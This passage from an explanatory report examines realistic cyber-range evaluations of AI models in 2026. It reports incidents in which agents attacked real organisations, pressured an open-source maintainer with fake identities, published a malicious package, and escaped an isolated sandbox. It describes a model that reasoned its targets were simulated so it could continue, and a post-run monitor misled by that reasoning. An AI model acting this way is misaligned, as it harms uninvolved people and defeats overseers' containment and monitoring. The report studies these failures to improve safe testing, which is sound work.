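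The savings would probably be much smaller on cyber ranges. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, five successes in ten attempts leave an interval nearly 60 points wide, and even twelve successes in twelve leave one about 24 points wide. An evaluator with a single range would run out of money long before the interval narrowed to 5 points. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller designs may save fewer runs, but cutting even a few can be worthwhile when each is long and expensive. The tool may help realistic testing mostly by freeing money that evaluators would otherwise spend on narrow tasks.

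### Open or private?

An open range lets outsiders look for mistakes, repeat the results and test models that the designers left out. The Fudan researchers have published their environments, data and software. But once a test is public, its solutions can spread, and developers can train on them or choose between versions of a model by how well they score on it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training AI models for cyber security, describes using a sample of 200 CyberGym tasks during development because running all 1,507 each time took too many resources. The final score is therefore no longer an independent check on the model, although this isn't cheating. Jiang and colleagues also offer 5,541 recorded attacks on their ranges as possible training material.

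A range that combines old flaws in new ways is only partly new to a model. An automated system can generate a network that no model has seen, but if the network contains published flaws, a model may have learned in training how to exploit each one.

Private ranges avoid much of this, but outsiders have to trust the people who run them. The faulty router in Zero Energy changes what the result means, and readers could not have found out about it without AISI's disclosure. That trust is harder to give when the owner also sells the test, as Irregular does.

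Keeping a range closed doesn't guarantee that its solutions stay secret. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues couldn't inspect the machines in Hack The Box's commercial labs or collect their logs, yet an agent found published solutions online. The company has also shut down Battlegrounds, a platform for live attack-and-defence matches, so nobody can repeat the experiments that depended on it.

A private range is usually better for comparing the newest models, because a leaked answer can invalidate the comparison. Open ranges are better for finding out whether a kind of test works, since other researchers can vary the defenders, budgets and scaffolds and check which results still hold.

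## Can realistic testing be done safely?

A model that can take over a convincing imitation of a company may also be able to attack a real company if it can reach one. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models had targeted real systems or people during cyber tests. Evaluators and security experts then began to debate whether to connect such tests to the internet at all.

### Why evaluators allowed internet access

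AISI connected some of its ranges to the internet because real attackers can go online, and a test that prevents this may understate what the model could do for them. It raised token budgets for much the same reason. The connection let agents download their own tools, as a human intruder would. AISI also had the developers' filters switched off, as it usually does when measuring a model's full ability.

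In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular makes a similar argument about its simulated campaigns. Attackers rely on the internet, so a scenario that cuts the model off from it is less realistic and a worse guide to how criminals might misuse the model after its release.

AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and now acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, because models trained to behave well had not seemed to need that instruction.

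Most of Anthropic's cyber tests, by contrast, were supposed to run offline.

### When the connection was deliberate

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, one established and one new, to compare the ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

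The agents didn't break out of AISI's sandbox. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them the connection. AISI also hadn't built any monitoring for these tests in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. 9 in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this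 way.

The internet connection also made the test less reliable as a measurement. Repeating a test averages out luck only if one attempt doesn't help the next. Evaluators can reset a sandbox between runs, but they can't reset the internet, so anything one attempt leaves there could help the next.

A faulty prompt also contributed. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond the test. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet.

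### When the connection was a mistake

Anthropic and Irregular, by contrast, meant their tests to be isolated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

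In one incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Irregular's environment also exposed real systems to other companies' models. In one scenario, the fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain, and an OpenAI model exploited the real website. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a testing environment accidentally gave Meta's models access to real systems too.

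In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The late discovery suggests that developers who have reported no incidents may have had some they haven't found yet.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But evaluators run a great many simulations. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and the connection stayed open, 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident:

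1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.39

The runs in which Anthropic's models reached real systems took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Long attempts show more of what a model can do, as AISI's budget experiments found, but they also give the model more time to find an unintended way out of the sandbox.

### When isolation failed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

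The three causes call for different remedies. AISI could have prevented its incident by refusing internet access. Anthropic and Irregular thought they had already done so, and needed to check that the connection was closed. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox. The incidents show that an evaluator can't assume a test is safe just because its targets are fictional. They don't show that realism is too dangerous, because only AISI's incident came directly from a decision to make a test more realistic.

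### Telling a real target from a simulated one

Realism may also make it harder for a model to recognise when it has left a test. Designers fill ranges with convincing companies, documents and websites, so a model can't infer from a realistic-looking target that it is outside the simulation, as Anthropic pointed out in July. Anthropic concluded at the time that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training.

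After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in a way that let it continue.

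AISI's researchers found a similar problem in simulated versions of their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, for invalid reasons, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

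Clear rules help with some models. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Newer models also behaved more safely in Anthropic's simulation of a test with no permitted solution, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

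A rate of 30% is still far too high for an evaluator to rely on the model not to cause harm. The real rate could be higher or lower, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

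### The dispute over connected tests

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, still favours giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He says that to measure what models can do, evaluators have to get them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Insurance Journal reports that others in the industry have made similar suggestions.

Irregular's argument is about content validity, and the company is right that an offline test leaves out the internet, which attackers use. But it gives no figure for how much a scenario's results change without internet access. It also sells the kind of test it is defending, and its own environment was involved in several of the incidents.

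More than 400 scientists want organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to start by air-gapping them, or disconnecting them from the internet entirely (*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, 2026). Their main reason is that nobody can yet predict well enough whether a connected model's actions will cause a security failure. They also expect future incidents to do far more damage, particularly to critical infrastructure. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

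The letter's signatories want an international body to set containment standards that would allow wider access, and to record failures so that researchers can learn from them. They aren't calling for a permanent ban on connected tests, so they and Lahav disagree mostly about what evaluators should do until such standards exist.

Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) also thought that the most capable models might need fully isolated environments, after ordinary network restrictions failed to contain the models in the OpenAI incident. Their concern applies to Lahav's proposal too, because giving a model partial internet access depends on similar restrictions.

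Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, worries that nobody knows how many victims there have been. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and some of the victims had noticed nothing, which supports his concern. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the debate comes too late because companies are already testing models on the internet, whether they intend to or not. But past exposure doesn't justify more, and evaluators can still close the connections they opened.

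A complete air gap is also hard for outside evaluators to achieve, because the models usually run on the developer's own servers and the test environment has to connect to them. Anthropic's rules for its testing partners permit a single outside connection, to the model itself. Removing that connection would require giving the evaluator a copy of the model to run inside the sealed environment. Hurel and colleagues' experts listed model theft among the risks of outside access.

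AISI and Anthropic have taken a position between the two sides. AISI says staff must now actively justify internet access rather than treat it as the default. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that cyber tests should run offline by default. If an outside evaluator requests an exception for an unreleased model, Anthropic will consider whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses such requests.

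Whether evaluators can grant many exceptions therefore depends on how good their monitoring is.

### Can anyone watch a connected model closely enough?

A program that guesses passwords or probes a server stands out in an ordinary company, but in a cyber test almost everything the model does looks like an attack. The monitor has to work out which attacks have the wrong target. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in its tests, and that there is far too much data for people to review it all.

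Incidents are so rare that even a fairly accurate monitor would raise far more false alarms than real ones, as malware detectors do in an ordinary office.

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The live monitors' results are encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, knowing what they needed to catch. They may be less reliable if future models misbehave differently.

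Monitoring also has to be fast. OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models and alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. That is faster than AISI's three days, but it might still be too slow when a model publishes something harmful. The malicious package from Anthropic's test reached 15 systems in about an hour. Blocking an action before it happens is much safer than reviewing it soon afterwards, as long as the monitor recognises the action as harmful.

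### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and promised that, before restarting them, it would tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. The report describes the changes as a first phase, with more to do.

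The limits on internet access are meant to be fine-grained, so that a range can keep the connections a test needs and block the rest. AISI already had controls like these in all its other evaluations. It allowed access in this one only so that agents could download tools, but the connection also let them contact strangers.

In its redesign, AISI assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, so it limits in advance how far the model could get. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

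Anthropic also paused its own tests and those that outside partners ran on unreleased models, and has since restarted them. Partners must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the challenge has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions about using the internet instead of claims about whether it is available. A model told "You do not have internet access" that finds a working connection may assume the internet is simulated. An instruction to stay off the internet applies whether or not the connection works.

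Some of these precautions should make scores more accurate as well as making tests safer. In the AISI incident and at least two of Anthropic's, the test itself was faulty because the prompt was misleading or the model couldn't easily reach its intended target. A fault like this can cause a capable model to fail and also gives it a reason to look elsewhere, so fixing the fault removes both problems.

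### What the limits cost in validity

Zero Energy is the best evidence that an offline test can be informative. AISI ran it without internet access in the autumn of 2026, and it still separated the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the models offline does not make the Astra successes less convincing, since an attacker with the same model and an internet connection would have more resources.

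Sol's failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded if it could have downloaded a tool or looked something up. The published results can't rule this out. Testing the same models on the same range with and without internet access would show how much the restriction matters, but the runs with access would bring back the risk that AISI is trying to avoid.

Running a test offline also stops a model from looking up published solutions, as an agent did on the Hack The Box lab. This helps when measuring whether the model can work out an attack for itself, but not whether a criminal could use it against an old, well-documented system.

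An offline range can't show how a model would use people and services outside its target. Real attackers deceive people, set up accounts with online services and attack companies through their suppliers. Evaluators can't let a model try these things on strangers, however good the monitoring, so they have to simulate the strangers. AISI does this in a newer evaluation of unsanctioned behaviour. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked through software suppliers without permission in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is about the model's conduct, which might be different if it knew the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation.

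Live monitoring can lower scores too, because a false alarm ends an attempt that might have succeeded. Long attacks suffer most. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in every 10,000. An attempt with 50 actions would end this way only about 0.5% of the time, but one with 1,000 actions would do so almost 10% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

As with refusals, leaving out the stopped runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that works quickly would have fewer runs stopped than one that explores thoroughly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting how many runs the monitor stopped and why.

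The requirement that every challenge have a solution may be the hardest for realistic tests to meet. It is a sensible precaution because AISI and Anthropic both found that models facing impossible tasks are more likely to go out of bounds. But some of the most informative tests, including Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, can't meet it. If evaluators used only challenges they knew how to solve, they would be much less able to find out whether a model can discover a weakness that people have missed. They have to rely more on isolation for tests like these.
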